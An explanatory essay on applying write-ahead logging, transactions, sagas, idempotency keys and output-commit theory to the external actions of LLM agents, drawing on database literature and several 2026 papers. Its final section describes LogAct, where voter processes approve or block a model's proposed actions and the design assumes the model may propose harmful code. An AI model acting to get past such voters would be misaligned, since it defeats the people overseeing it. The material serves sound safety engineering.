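# Write-ahead logging and transactional commit for the actions of LLM agents

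## Write-ahead logs, transactions and the actions of AI agents

In write-ahead logging, a database records each change in a durable log before making it. If the machine fails halfway, the database reads the log on restart and either finishes the interrupted work or undoes it. It does this for each transaction, a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. Database engineers developed both ideas for uses such as bank accounts and airline seats. Several research groups are now applying them to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent may send emails, edit files and pay for things during one task, and may discover only near the end that the task cannot succeed.

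### When an agent's action becomes permanent

An agent runs in a loop. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system built at Meta, describes the loop as observation, inference and action. The runtime, the software around the model, collects the current state of the task and sends it to the model. The model's answer contains a proposed action. The runtime carries it out, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the loop until the task is done. The proposed action is usually a tool call, a request to run a named operation such as writing a file or charging a card. In some agents, the model instead writes a block of Python, which the runtime executes.

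This loop does not separate trying an action from making it final. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) observes that common agent orchestrators treat a tool's effect (the change it makes outside the model) as settled when the tool returns. The main reason is that the service handling the call commits the change before it replies. When a booking service's reply arrives, for example, the service has already committed its own transaction and the seat is sold, whatever the agent decides next.

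Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described the same difficulty for human travel agents. An airline or hotel treats each dealing with the travel agent as a complete transaction, so the agent cannot abort it afterwards and can only run another transaction that reverses it. The customer, however, thinks of the whole trip as one transaction. Gray wrote that the transaction concept, as it then stood, "crumbles under this example".

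Agent frameworks offer checkpoints, retries and timeouts. A checkpoint restores the agent's own memory to an earlier point, but as Mohammadi and colleagues point out, it does not undo an email, a booking or a remote update. An agent restored to the moment before it sent an email may well send it again. This matters less for a coding agent working in a single git repository, because the version history covers nearly everything it touches. Balakrishnan and colleagues contrast that case with an agent that has mistakenly begun to delete a production job together with its telemetry, metadata and databases. These are spread across many services that other people are using, so no one can restore them all to an earlier snapshot.

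### The write-ahead rule

Databases face a smaller version of the problem. A database keeps its data on disk in fixed-size blocks called pages. To change a value, it copies the page into memory, alters the copy, and writes it back later. A crash erases the copies in memory, and the disk may be left with only part of a change if the database had written back some of the altered pages but not others.

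Under the write-ahead rule, as stated in *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992), the log records that describe a change must be on stable storage, meaning storage that survives a crash, before the changed page may replace the old version on disk. Under a companion rule for commits, the database may not treat a transaction as complete until all its log records, including the one that marks the commit, are on stable storage. The first rule lets the database undo a change that reached the disk before its transaction committed, and the second lets it redo a committed change that had not yet reached the disk. The database can therefore write pages in whatever order is fastest.

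In this example, a database transfers 100 euros from account A, which holds 500 euros, to account B, which holds 200. Account A is stored on page 1 and account B on page 2. Every log record has a log sequence number (LSN), and the numbers only go up. The database records on each page the LSN of the latest change to it.

| LSN | Log record | Old value | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Transfer changes account A (page 1) | 500 | 400 |
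| 20 | Transfer changes account B (page 2) | 200 | 300 |
| 30 | Transfer commits | – | – |

Suppose the power fails when records 10 and 20 are on stable storage but record 30 is not. The database has written page 1 back to disk, but not page 2. The disk now has 400 euros in A and 200 in B, so 100 euros are missing. On restart, ARIES goes through the log in three passes.

The analysis pass reads the log from the last checkpoint to the end and identifies which transactions were still open and which pages may lack their latest changes. The transfer has no commit record, so it goes on the list of transactions to roll back.

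The redo pass reapplies logged changes that are missing from the pages, including those of transactions that will be rolled back. For each record, it compares the LSN with the stamp on the page and reapplies the change only if the stamp is lower. Page 1 has the stamp 10, so record 10 needs no work. Page 2 has an older stamp, so the database reapplies record 20 and B becomes 300. Redoing every missing change restores the database to its exact state at the crash, so it can then roll back the unfinished transactions as it would in normal operation.

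The undo pass then works backwards, setting B to 200 and then A to 500. For each step it writes a compensation log record, which describes the reversal and points to the next record to undo. If the power fails again between the two steps, the next restart redoes the reversal of B, follows the pointer to record 10, and continues undoing from there. Mohan and colleagues report that several commercial systems of the time could undo the same change more than once, or undo their own undos, and that this caused severe problems for customers.

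If the failure instead comes just after record 30 reaches stable storage, and neither updated page has been written to disk, the balances on disk are still 500 and 200. The analysis pass finds the commit record, the redo pass applies records 10 and 20, and the undo pass has nothing to do. The accounts end at 400 and 300.

An agent runtime can easily copy the order of events by logging each intended action before taking it. Recovery is harder to copy. It relies on log records that contain enough information to reverse any change, but Balakrishnan and colleagues note that an agent's action may be arbitrary code with no fixed schema and no known inverse. Recovery relies just as much on the page stamp, which ARIES uses to check whether a logged change happened. If a runtime restarts and finds "charge the card" in its log with no result after it, it has no such stamp to read on the payment company's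 side.

### The four properties of a transaction

In *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, Haerder and Reuter (1983) named the four properties of a transaction now abbreviated as ACID, using the same money transfer as their standard example. Atomicity means that either both balances change or neither does, and that the user can tell which. Consistency means that a transaction that ends normally leaves the database in a legal state, so a transfer must not create or destroy money. Isolation hides a transaction's intermediate steps from other transactions running at the same time, so no report adds up the accounts while 100 euros are in neither. Durability means that the result of a committed transaction survives any later malfunction, and that only a further transaction can reverse it.

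Logging and recovery supply atomicity and durability, but not consistency. Haerder and Reuter could almost take consistency for granted, because a programmer had written the transfer program beforehand and a successful run was correct by definition. An agent's model composes the transaction as it runs and may get it wrong, so *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) includes a check in its definition. An agentic transaction is a finite sequence of steps, each made up of the context given to the model, the action it chose and the feedback from the environment. It commits only if the run satisfies the task's conditions and preserves all "semantic invariants", which are rules about the meaning of the result, such as a spending limit. Otherwise the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

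Isolation is harder to maintain when transactions are long. The usual method is locking, in which a transaction locks each record it uses and others that need the record wait until it finishes. The wait is tolerable for the transactions Haerder and Reuter had in mind, which took between 10 milliseconds and a second. An agent may call the model dozens of times between its first read and its last write, so others could wait much longer.

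### Conflicts between transactions, and agreement between databases

Optimistic concurrency control avoids holding locks for long periods. Kung and Robinson's *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981) divides a transaction into a read phase, a validation phase and, if the transaction changes anything, a write phase. The transaction reads without restriction and prepares its changes privately. Before writing them to the database, the system checks whether another transaction has interfered with what the first one read. If so, the first transaction starts again.

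The method suits agents in at least one respect, because validation before the write catches conflicts that arise between calls. Suppose an agent finds a free hour in a shared calendar, spends forty seconds composing an invitation, and then books the hour, which another agent has taken in the meantime. Locking the calendar during each call would not have prevented the conflict. Mohammadi and colleagues call this problem the read–plan–write gap, and add that a lock on the whole workflow would close it only by making unrelated work queue as well. When validation finds a conflict, the attempt is wasted, including the model calls that went into it.

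A transaction that spans several databases, as when A and B are accounts at different banks, needs a different protocol. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks every participant whether it can commit. Before voting yes, a participant writes its changes and its vote to stable storage, and after voting yes it may not abort on its own. If all vote yes, the coordinator records the decision to commit and then announces it. If any participant votes no, the transaction is aborted everywhere. Gray compared the protocol to a wedding, where the minister asks both people for an "I do" before pronouncing them married.

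The protocol is vulnerable between a participant's vote and the announcement of the outcome. A participant that loses contact in that interval is "in doubt" because it does not know whether the others committed. According to Teradata's database manual *In-Doubt Resolution*, such a participant cannot act unilaterally and must wait for an automatic or manual resolution. After a crash, ARIES reacquires the locks of in-doubt transactions so that nothing else touches the data in the meantime. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) points out that the protocol blocks if the coordinator fails, and proposes a version with 2F+1 coordinators that makes progress as long as F+1 of them are working.

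Doubt between databases about a transaction's outcome is unpleasant but temporary. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, identify this as where agents differ from the classical setting. An outside tool doesn't take part in a recovery protocol, so after a timeout the runtime stays in doubt unless the tool provides a way to find out what happened. Two-phase commit also needs every participant to honour a "prepare" request, which an ordinary email service doesn't support.

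### Sagas, outboxes, idempotency keys and durable execution

Engineers had met long transactions and uncooperative services well before agents existed, and they had settled for weaker guarantees. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, each of which commits at once and releases its locks. Every step Ti, except possibly the last, comes with a compensating transaction Ci that cancels it. The system then guarantees one of two histories. Either all the steps run,

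T1, T2, …, Tn

or the saga stops after some step j and the compensations run in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Unlike the undo pass of ARIES, compensation reverses a step's effect without restoring the earlier state. In the saga paper's airline example, Ti reserves a seat and Ci cancels the reservation. Ci cannot put back the old number of reservations, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since, so it subtracts one from the current number. A saga also gives up isolation, since other transactions can see and act on a reservation that is later cancelled. Compensation requires a Ci, and for some actions nobody can write one.

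Gray distinguished "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which cannot be undone, and required the system to defer them until commit. During the transaction, the system only logs the actions it will have to take. After the commit, it carries them out. Each log entry has an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that a restart after a crash does not carry out the same entry twice.

Programmers now use much the same scheme under the name transactional outbox. Suppose a shop must store an order and email a confirmation. If it stores the order first and crashes before sending the email, the customer hears nothing. If it sends the email first and crashes before storing the order, the customer has a confirmation for an order that does not exist. With an outbox, the shop writes the order and the text of the email to its database in one transaction, so neither is saved without the other. A separate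 process then sends the waiting emails. The customer can still get the same email twice, because that process may crash after sending it but before marking it as sent.

Idempotency keys solve that problem if the receiving service supports them. The caller attaches an identifier to the request, and the service carries out only one request with that identifier, however many arrive. The caller must assign one key to each intended action and reuse it on every retry, because the service treats a request with a new key as a new action. Some operations are harmless to repeat without a key. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives cancelling an order as an example, and lists sending an email and adding an item to a cart among the operations where a repeat duplicates the action.

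Durable execution combines several of these techniques. A durable-execution system records the result of each finished step of a program. After a crash, it reruns the program from the start but reuses the recorded results, so new work begins where the program stopped. The log records a program's progress instead of changes to a database's pages. In an example from the documentation of Restate, one such system, a workflow books a flight, a car and a hotel. When the hotel is full, the workflow runs the compensations for the flight and the car. The documentation tells developers to make the compensations idempotent too.

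Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that this approach suits agents badly because the developer must specify the control flow and a compensating action for every step in advance, while an agent's next step comes from a model at run time. They seem to overstate the problem with control flow, since Restate describes its workflows as regular code, which can run a loop where a model's answers determine the next step. The missing compensating actions are a more serious problem, as is the possibility that a model gives a different answer when asked again after a crash.

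### Three classes of effect

The technique that applies depends on what can happen to an effect after the call. Mohammadi and colleagues have the developer assign each tool to a class on this basis, and the class determines what the runtime does when the agent calls the tool, when the transaction commits and when it aborts.

| Class of effect | Examples | At the call | At commit | At abort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
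| Can be undone | Database write, refundable reservation | Runs at once | Stands as final | Runtime runs a compensation |
| Can be delayed | Write to a local file, change to in-memory state | Runtime stages it | Runtime applies it | Runtime discards it |
| Irreversible once released | Email, bank transfer, physical action | Runtime holds the call back | Runtime makes the call | Runtime drops the call |

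Effects of the last two kinds look alike before the commit because the runtime holds back both. They differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. If the runtime applies a file change too soon, it can usually restore the file from a copy, but it can do nothing useful about an email sent too soon. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a slightly different main distinction, between local changes, which a transaction can roll back, and effects that make information or behaviour visible outside. At commit, the system must determine whether each outside effect is still staged and whether it is authorised for release.

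When the runtime holds back a call, the model still needs a response to continue, so the runtime returns an acknowledgement, for example that an email is in the queue. This works for an email, but it works less well when the next step depends on the call's real result, such as a booking reference or the other party's reaction to an offer.

The classes are also less distinct than they appear in the table. The same tool can fall into different classes from one call to the next, since a booking service may sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets. Some actions can be only partly undone, as when a hotel cancels a reservation but keeps a fee. A runtime also has to account for more than reversibility. Trofimov and Novikov warn against putting every operation on a single scale from reversible to irreversible, because whether an operation is safe to repeat, and whether two operations give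 the same result in either order, are separate matters. Deleting a record is safe to repeat, but the result can depend on what runs before it. Adding one to a counter is not safe to repeat, but several increments give the same total in any order.

### A trip on a 1,500-euro budget

In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has 1,500 euros to book a trip. To save time, it books a non-refundable flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros in parallel.

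If the calls take effect immediately, both succeed. The runtime then has two confirmations totalling 1,600 euros, which is 100 over the budget, so the workflow aborts. It cancels the hotel and tries to cancel the flight, but the ticket is non-refundable, and the user is left with a 900-euro flight and no hotel. A saga would not have prevented this, because the flight booking has no compensating action. Better error handling for the individual calls would not have helped either, because both calls succeeded and no message was lost.

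With logging and staging, the same plan could run as follows.

1. The runtime logs the intention to book the flight and asks the airline for a quote, which is 900 euros. In parallel it logs the intention to book the hotel and gets a quote of 700 euros.
2. It stages both bookings and tells the model that they are prepared but not yet made.
3. When the agent has finished planning, the runtime closes the transaction to further actions and checks the budget. The sum is 1,600 euros, and the limit is 1,500.
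4. The runtime writes an abort record to the log and discards both bookings. Nobody has charged the user anything.

The model can then plan again. If it finds a hotel for 550 euros, the total is 1,450 and the check passes. The runtime writes a commit record and releases the bookings, each with an idempotency key if the service accepts one. It makes sense to release the hotel first and the flight last, because the runtime can still drop the flight if the hotel booking fails, and can cancel the hotel if the flight booking fails.

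If the runtime crashes partway through, it uses the log to recover when it restarts. If it finds staged bookings but no commit record, it can safely discard the bookings because none have been released. If it finds a commit record, it must finish releasing them, and may have to work out which ones it had already released. These cases correspond to undo and redo in ARIES, except that to finish the releases, the runtime depends on what information the airline and the hotel can provide.

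All of this depends on step 1. The runtime could check the budget before buying anything only because the airline gave a price without selling a ticket. Trofimov and Novikov name two ways a service can allow such a check. It can offer a read-only quote or a hold, which is a provisional booking that expires unless the customer confirms it.

A quote leaves nothing to clean up, but the price may change before the runtime commits, so the runtime needs either a quote that stays valid for a stated period or a second price check just before release. A hold fixes the price and reserves the seat, but it is itself an effect, because other customers can't book that seat while the hold lasts. Restate notes that reserve-then-confirm services usually cancel an unconfirmed reservation after a timeout. This frees the seat if the runtime crashes and never recovers, but it also means that a slow agent may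 try to commit after the hold has expired.

If the airline offers neither, and the agent learns the final price only by paying it, staging the call achieves little. However long the runtime delays the booking, it still can't include the flight's price in the total. Booking one thing at a time helps somewhat. Once the flight has cost 900 euros, the agent knows that it has 600 left for a hotel. But if no hotel costs 600 euros or less, the user again has a flight but no hotel.

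## Formal analysis of what can be guaranteed for outside effects

### Output that cannot be taken back

In the 1980s, researchers studied effects that cannot be undone in systems of programs that exchange messages. In rollback recovery, each program saves checkpoints of its state and often logs the messages it receives. After a crash, the programs return to a consistent set of saved states and continue. A printer cannot return to an earlier state, and neither can a cash machine that has paid out. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) represents everything of this kind as one "outside world process", which cannot roll back, keep state or take part in recovery.

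Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends, whatever fails later. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem and credit it to Strom and Yemini (1985). For example, an agent's model chooses one of two equally good hotels, the runtime books it, and the machine crashes before the runtime has logged the model's answer. After the restart, the runtime queries the model again, and the model picks the other hotel. The customer now has two bookings, and the restored state has no record of the first. If the runtime had logged the answer before making the booking, it would have restarted with the same choice.

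Recovery from a log assumes piecewise determinism, which means that a program behaves predictably between unpredictable events and that the system can identify and log each of those events. A model's answer is such an event, and so is a tool's result, because the outside world may be unable to supply the same input twice. Systems therefore usually save each input to stable storage before the program uses it.

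Logging every event before continuing is slow. Strom and Yemini's method lets programs continue before their events are logged and delays only the output. Their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, gives an example in which one program sends a message to a second, which then sends a page to a printer. The second program has logged the message, but the first has not yet logged the input that caused it to send the message. If the first program crashed now, it might never produce the message again, so the system holds the page. To detect such cases, every message carries a list of the latest event at each program on which it depends. The system releases the page once each program's log is complete up to its listed event. The same method would suit agents that pass work to one another, since an email from one agent may depend on an unlogged answer from another.

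The patent also covers receivers such as databases, which, unlike a printer, can accept a message early, run the transaction, and then wait for a signal to commit or abort. If the message turns out to depend on lost work, the database aborts the transaction, which wastes some computation but leaves nothing to repair.

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) applies the output commit rule to agents. Its recovery guarantee covers an effect only if the system alone can modify the place where the effect occurs and can restore it to its earlier state. A payment meets neither condition, so the system either delays the payment until the state it depends on is durable or compensates for it afterwards.

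Output commit ensures that a restarted runtime still has a record of what it sent and why. But the record may never show whether a service carried out the call, and the workflow may still abort for an ordinary reason, such as a denied approval, even if no machine has failed.

### Events in the world and the runtime's observations

Trofimov and Novikov built a model that covers both problems. Its central object is an effect history, which records what happened in the world separately from what the runtime observed. For example, a payment either took place or did not, but the runtime's observation of it can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". The histories that database theorists use to define isolation contain only reads and writes. They don't need this separation because the database performs those operations itself.

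An effect history has two levels. The lower level contains tool calls and their effects, and a retry counts as another attempt at the same logical operation. The upper level contains workflows made up of those calls, and each workflow eventually commits or aborts. A workflow specifies which operations must have taken effect if it commits. An effect survives if it happened and no compensation neutralised it. An execution is safe if the surviving effects are consistent with how the workflow ended. The levels are relative, because the agent's single call to book a flight is a whole workflow at the airline. A timeout inside that workflow leaves the agent with an unknown outcome.

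Trofimov and Novikov use the model to define eight anomalies in three families. Uncertainty anomalies arise from unknown outcomes, workflow anomalies from the order and structure of the agent's own work, and interaction anomalies from contact with others.

| Family | Anomaly | Example | What rules it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The runtime repeats an unacknowledged payment, and both payments go through | A service that recognises repeats |
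| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The runtime assumes that a payment succeeded and commits the order, but there was no payment | An authoritative answer about the outcome; joint commit if there are several effects |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The runtime refunds a payment that may never have happened | An authoritative answer before the refund |
| Workflow | Residue | The trip is off, but the non-refundable ticket remains | A way to hold back or neutralise the effect |
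| Workflow | Premature effect | An agent sends a job offer before the approval, which the manager then denies | A preview or a provisional hold |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | One branch of the work sends invitations naming a room that another branch reserved and then released | Tracking of dependencies, and control over when dependent effects commit |
| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same file, both based on the same old version | Coordination at the shared resource |
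| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who can see the offer, and when |

Some of the definitions are narrower than their names suggest. A step that the agent forgot to plan does not count as a missing effect. An orphaned compensation counts as an anomaly as soon as the runtime issues a refund without knowing whether the payment happened, even if the payment turns out to have gone through. If the refund operation itself checks for the payment and does nothing when it finds none, there is no anomaly, because the refund is safe whether or not the payment happened.

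Contaminated speculation corresponds to a dirty read in databases, in which one transaction uses another's uncommitted data and the other then rolls back. The organiser in the example would have a problem even if she could recall the invitations, because they name a room she no longer has. In phantom compensation, an action also depends on something withdrawn, but the supplier takes that action. No call from the runtime produced it, so the runtime cannot undo it through compensation.

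Updates do not conflict if they commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. If they do not commute but can be undone, a conflict can still happen, but the runtime can repair it by rolling back one update and applying it again on top of the other.

Trofimov and Novikov also define four guarantee profiles that let a runtime's designers state which anomalies it excludes. An unknown-safe runtime excludes the three anomalies of uncertainty. A compensation-safe one excludes residue, if its compensations are correct and succeed. A speculation-safe one excludes premature effects and contaminated speculation, and an externally mediated one excludes conflicting effects and phantom compensation where the tools allow it. A more demanding profile is not always available. For example, an agent that negotiates for a user has to send an offer to learn how the other side reacts, and withdraw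 it later if necessary. None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared with the catalogue covers all of it, and none controls the reactions of outsiders.

Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but have not proved, that every loss of control expressible in their model belongs to one of the three families. They deliberately exclude some failures, including most cases where a single workflow's effects occur in the wrong order. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, formally defines that failure as a case where an operation issues at least two writes in one order and the runtime releases them in another. For example, a shop's agent might issue an order to the warehouse and then a message telling the customer that the order has been placed. If the runtime sends the message first and the warehouse then rejects the order because it is out of stock,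 the customer has already read a false confirmation.

### Four limits on what a runtime can do alone

What can a runtime guarantee if the only thing it can do with a tool is call it? Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits.

A runtime cannot guarantee that it will end a workflow correctly if it cannot find out whether an outside action took effect. Suppose a payment request times out and the payment company offers no way to check its outcome. The runtime must still end the workflow, and each of its options is wrong either if the payment went through or if it did not.

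| Runtime's decision | If the payment went through | If it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay again | Duplicated effect | Correct result |
| Commit the order | Correct result | Missing effect |
| Refund the payment | Payment reversed, by a lucky guess | Orphaned compensation |
| Abort without a refund | Residue | Correct result |

The runtime can avoid the choice by waiting, but then the workflow never ends. To resolve the doubt, the tool must provide a durable acknowledgement, an operation that reports the status of an earlier request, or a safe retry that returns the original result. A status operation may not help if the runtime cannot refer to the request. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has an experimental feature in which a long-running call returns a handle that the runtime can use to request the result later. If the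 reply containing the handle is lost, the runtime cannot use it to check whether the tool accepted the call.

A runtime also has no general way to repair a conflict between effects that cannot be undone. Suppose two agents each email the whole staff about the same meeting, naming different rooms. The runtime cannot withdraw the emails and resend them in a sensible order. A third email may clear up the confusion, but that solution is specific to this case. To prevent such conflicts in general, a mediator has to put the calls in order before any of them runs.

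Compensation also cannot undo other people's reactions. If a supplier has bought materials because of an offer, withdrawing the offer does not undo the purchase. The runtime can only control whether the supplier sees the offer before it is final.

The last limit applies when a workflow must release irreversible effects at several services. If the runtime crashes after the first release, or the second service keeps rejecting the request, the runtime may be unable to finish the work or undo it. Committing then leaves a required effect missing, and aborting leaves the first effect in place. In the travel example, it helped to book the refundable hotel before the non-refundable flight. With two non-refundable bookings, neither order is safe, so the services would have to support a prepare step, as in two-phase commit.

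Trofimov and Novikov present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work. For some of the limits, the missing proof matters little. For example, a runtime cannot undo two irreversible effects and redo them in another order, which follows almost directly from the word "irreversible". The limit on unknown outcomes is a stronger claim, since it rules out every possible protocol, including those that combine waiting with repeated checks.

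### Why checking before a retry is not enough

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proved a version of that limit for runtimes that check before they retry. The aim is exactly-once behaviour, in which each required effect happens exactly once. A double charge counts as a failure even if the agent refunds one of the charges.

After a timeout, an agent can look for the effect and repeat the request only if the effect is absent. This works if the original request has already succeeded or will never succeed. It can fail with a late commit, when the request is still on its way and takes effect after the agent has stopped waiting. Even if the request has already succeeded, the agent can miss the effect because of the read lag λ, the time between an effect and its appearance in a search or listing.

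Li's Proposition 1 is about a write that is unsafe to repeat, has no idempotency key and has timed out. It compares a world in which the request never executes with one in which it executes after a delay δ. If a policy's actions depend only on what it observes, and it is certain to complete the task within time T in the first world, then it causes a duplicate in the second world for every δ greater than T + λ.

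1. If the original request never executes, only a second request can complete the task. The policy must therefore send one within T of the timeout.
2. If the original is merely late, every check up to that moment finds nothing, just as in the first world.
3. The policy has made identical observations in the two worlds, so it sends the second request in both.
4. In the second world the original then executes as well, and the effect has happened twice.

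Suppose an agent's email request has timed out. The Sent folder shows a message 120 seconds after it goes out, so the agent checks the folder at 125 seconds and sends the email again at 130. For simplicity, assume that the second request executes at once.

| Time since the timeout | Original never executes | Original executes after 300 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 s | Folder is empty | Folder is empty |
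| 130 s | Agent sends the email again | Agent sends the email again |
| 250 s | Folder shows one email | Folder shows one email |
| 300 s | Nothing happens | Original email goes out |
| 420 s | Folder shows one email | Folder shows two emails |

Here T is 130 seconds and λ is 120 seconds, so the proposition applies to any delay above 250 seconds. This condition is stricter than the proof needs, because a duplicate occurs whenever the agent retries before the original becomes visible. For example, if the original goes out after only 90 seconds, the folder will not show it until 210 seconds, so the check at 125 seconds finds nothing and the retry at 130 seconds creates a duplicate. Agents in Li's experiments often retried too early because they waited for the documented read lag but counted from the error instead of from the unknown time of the late commit.

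Waiting works if the service guarantees a limit on how long a request can stay in flight. If no request executes more than 100 seconds after the timeout, the agent can wait 220 seconds (100 for the request and 120 for the folder) and rely on what it finds. Without such a limit, any finite wait may be too short, and Li observes that few services document one.

The agent can also give up the guarantee of completing the task. The proof depends on the policy always sending a second request when the first has permanently failed, so it does not apply to a policy that sometimes stops and reports an unknown outcome. It also does not apply to a policy that asks a person who can see the service's internal records, though a person who sees only the same Sent folder as the agent can't determine the outcome any better than the agent can.

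Proposition 1 also makes the request for a status operation more precise. The service must accurately report both what has happened so far and whether an earlier request could still take effect. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its description of services, by treating the authority of a query separately from its finality.

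### Why the same key is enough, and for how long

With idempotency keys, the runtime can retry a request without first finding out what happened to the earlier attempt. Li's Proposition 2 assumes that a service executes the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. If a batch request stops halfway, a repeat with the same key must resume where it stopped. Under these conditions, a runtime achieves exactly-once behaviour by resending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

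The proof has two halves. The original request and all its repeats carry one key, so at most one of them has an effect. The runtime keeps trying until the service acknowledges the request, so at least one does. This covers all five outcomes that Li distinguishes:

- If the original never executed, a repeat does the work.
- If it executed and the reply got lost, a repeat returns the original result.
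- If it is late, whichever copy arrives first takes effect and the others do nothing.
- If it was a batch that stopped partway, a repeat completes the remaining items.
- If the network delivered it twice, the service ignores the second copy.

As the last case shows, even the first attempt needs a key. A request that the network delivers twice can return an ordinary success message, so the agent has no reason to check.

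"Until it gets an acknowledgement" assumes that the service eventually answers. The runtime must also still have the key after a crash, so it has to log the key before sending the request, which is the output commit problem again. It should log the request too, because Stripe, the payment company whose rules Li's simulated billing service follows, rejects a repeated key with different parameters. If the model rewrote its request after a restart and the runtime sent it under the old key, there would be no second charge, but no acknowledgement either.

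Andreakis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log*, used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that a more detailed log on the runtime's side cannot replace the key. The proof applies to a relay such as the sending process of a transactional outbox. Whether the relay crashes just before or just after the mail service accepts an email, it has the same records, including the order log, the list of waiting emails, the acknowledgements, the restart count and the progress marker. Any recovery procedure that reads only these records must do the same thing in both cases, so it either sends one email twice or leaves one unsent. The same is true of an agent runtime whose log ends with an intended charge.

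Andreakis then considered a receiver whose complete and current record of accepted requests can be read during recovery. If no request is still in flight, recovery can work out exactly what is missing. If one is, the method fails for much the same reason as in Li's proof. Andreakis restored the guarantee with a fence. Each request carries the number of the run that sent it, and during recovery the receiver starts refusing requests from earlier runs. Recovery must read the record, deliver what is missing and raise the fence in one indivisible step. However, the fence may also turn away an old request that would have completed some later piece of work.

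A fence also helps when two workers attempt the same recovery. If the software that supervises an agent loses contact with a worker that is still alive and starts a replacement, both workers can read the receiver's record, correctly see that an email is missing, and send it. In Andreakis's solution, a worker must claim the recovery at the receiver before it reads the record. Once a later claim replaces that one, the receiver rejects anything the earlier worker sends.

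An idempotency key protects a request only while the service stores the key. Andreakis proved that a receiver with limited memory can process a valid repeat as new work once it has discarded its record of the original. Stripe may remove keys after 24 hours, so a runtime that retries a payment with its original key after a two-day outage could charge the customer again. Proposition 2 excludes this case only because it assumes that each key works at most once, with no time limit.

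Zhu and colleagues combine these conditions in a controller that decides what to do next. The controller keeps a list of every situation compatible with what it has observed, including those in which requests are still in flight. It rejects an action that would cause a new violation in any of those situations, however unlikely. It declares a task complete only if the task is complete in all of them and will remain so after every accepted request has taken effect. An empty search result or an expired key alone is therefore not enough to permit a retry. The same rules apply to a refund, because it can also time out and leave a second unknown outcome.

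This caution leaves some tasks unresolved. Zhu and colleagues tested the procedure on 37 simulated cases, several of them deliberately difficult, such as requests with no known time limit and compensations with unclear results. A version that planned several steps ahead certified completion in 28 cases, as did each of three simpler strategies with the same safety check. The extra planning saved a few simulated fees but did not increase the number of completions. In these cases, the information available from the services seems to have mattered more than the controller's strategy for using it.

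### Wrong decisions, false declarations and unknown frequencies

A runtime that excludes all eight anomalies could still book a flight to the wrong city. Trofimov and Novikov place such planning errors, along with security violations, outside their model. An idempotency key does not help, since it makes a mistaken payment as reliable as a correct one. Someone or something has to judge whether the action is right before the runtime releases it.

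The proofs also assume that each tool behaves as declared. If a service promises to remember keys for a day but loses them after an hour, a retry in the second hour creates a new charge and returns an ordinary success message, so the runtime cannot detect the problem from the response. The controller built by Zhu and colleagues stops with an error if an observation contradicts every situation on its list, but it misses false declarations that produce no such contradiction. Trofimov and Novikov recommend that tool descriptions distinguish established properties from assumed or unknown ones, which would at least let a runtime identify where it is taking a risk.

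The proofs also don't establish how often failures occur. Proposition 1 shows that any policy guaranteed to finish by checking and retrying will fail under some delay. If only one request in ten million stayed in flight for more than five minutes, a shop might reasonably wait five minutes and accept the remaining risk, although a bank moving large sums might not. To make that choice, an engineer needs to know the distribution of delays at the particular service and the cost of a duplicate. Li's experiments with long delays use a distribution chosen for the benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues set the input probabilities for their planner themselves. Trofimov and Novikov leave a model that weighs the cost of each anomaly against the cost of compensating for it to future work.

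## Prototypes that log each intended action before running it

### From proposal to result in LogAct

LogAct, built at Meta, logs each intended action and checks whether it should run. Four kinds of process share the log: a driver, one or more voters, a decider and an executor. Each waits for certain types of entry and responds by appending an entry of its own.

1. The request enters the log as a mail entry. The driver sends it to the agent's model and appends the answer. If the answer proposes an action, such as code that deletes a folder, the driver appends that action as a separate entry, the intention.
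2. Each voter reads the intention and appends a vote. A voter may apply fixed rules, such as a list of folders that the agent may delete, or it may ask a model for a judgement.
3. The decider applies the current voting policy and appends a commit or an abort.
4. After a commit, the executor runs the code and appends the result. After an abort, nothing runs. Either way, the driver reports back to the model and the loop starts again.

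The voting policy is an entry in the log. One policy commits every intention without a vote, another follows the first vote, and others require certain voters to agree. When an administrator appends a new policy, all processes switch to it at the same point in the log.

A commit in LogAct guarantees less than a commit in a database. It permits the executor to run one intention, whose effect becomes permanent as soon as the tool or service acts. LogAct does not hold back a group of intentions until all of them have been approved. On the 1,500-euro trip, a voter that reads the log could block the 700-euro hotel because the agent has already spent 900 euros, but the flight would still be booked.

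### Keeping the executor away from the votes

The log enforces access rights for each type of entry. Voters can append votes but not commits, and only administrators can append policies. These limits matter most for the executor, because it runs code that a model wrote. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the model may propose anything, even harmful code, and that voters will sometimes approve it.

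- The code damages the outside environment. The log still contains an accurate account of what the executor did.
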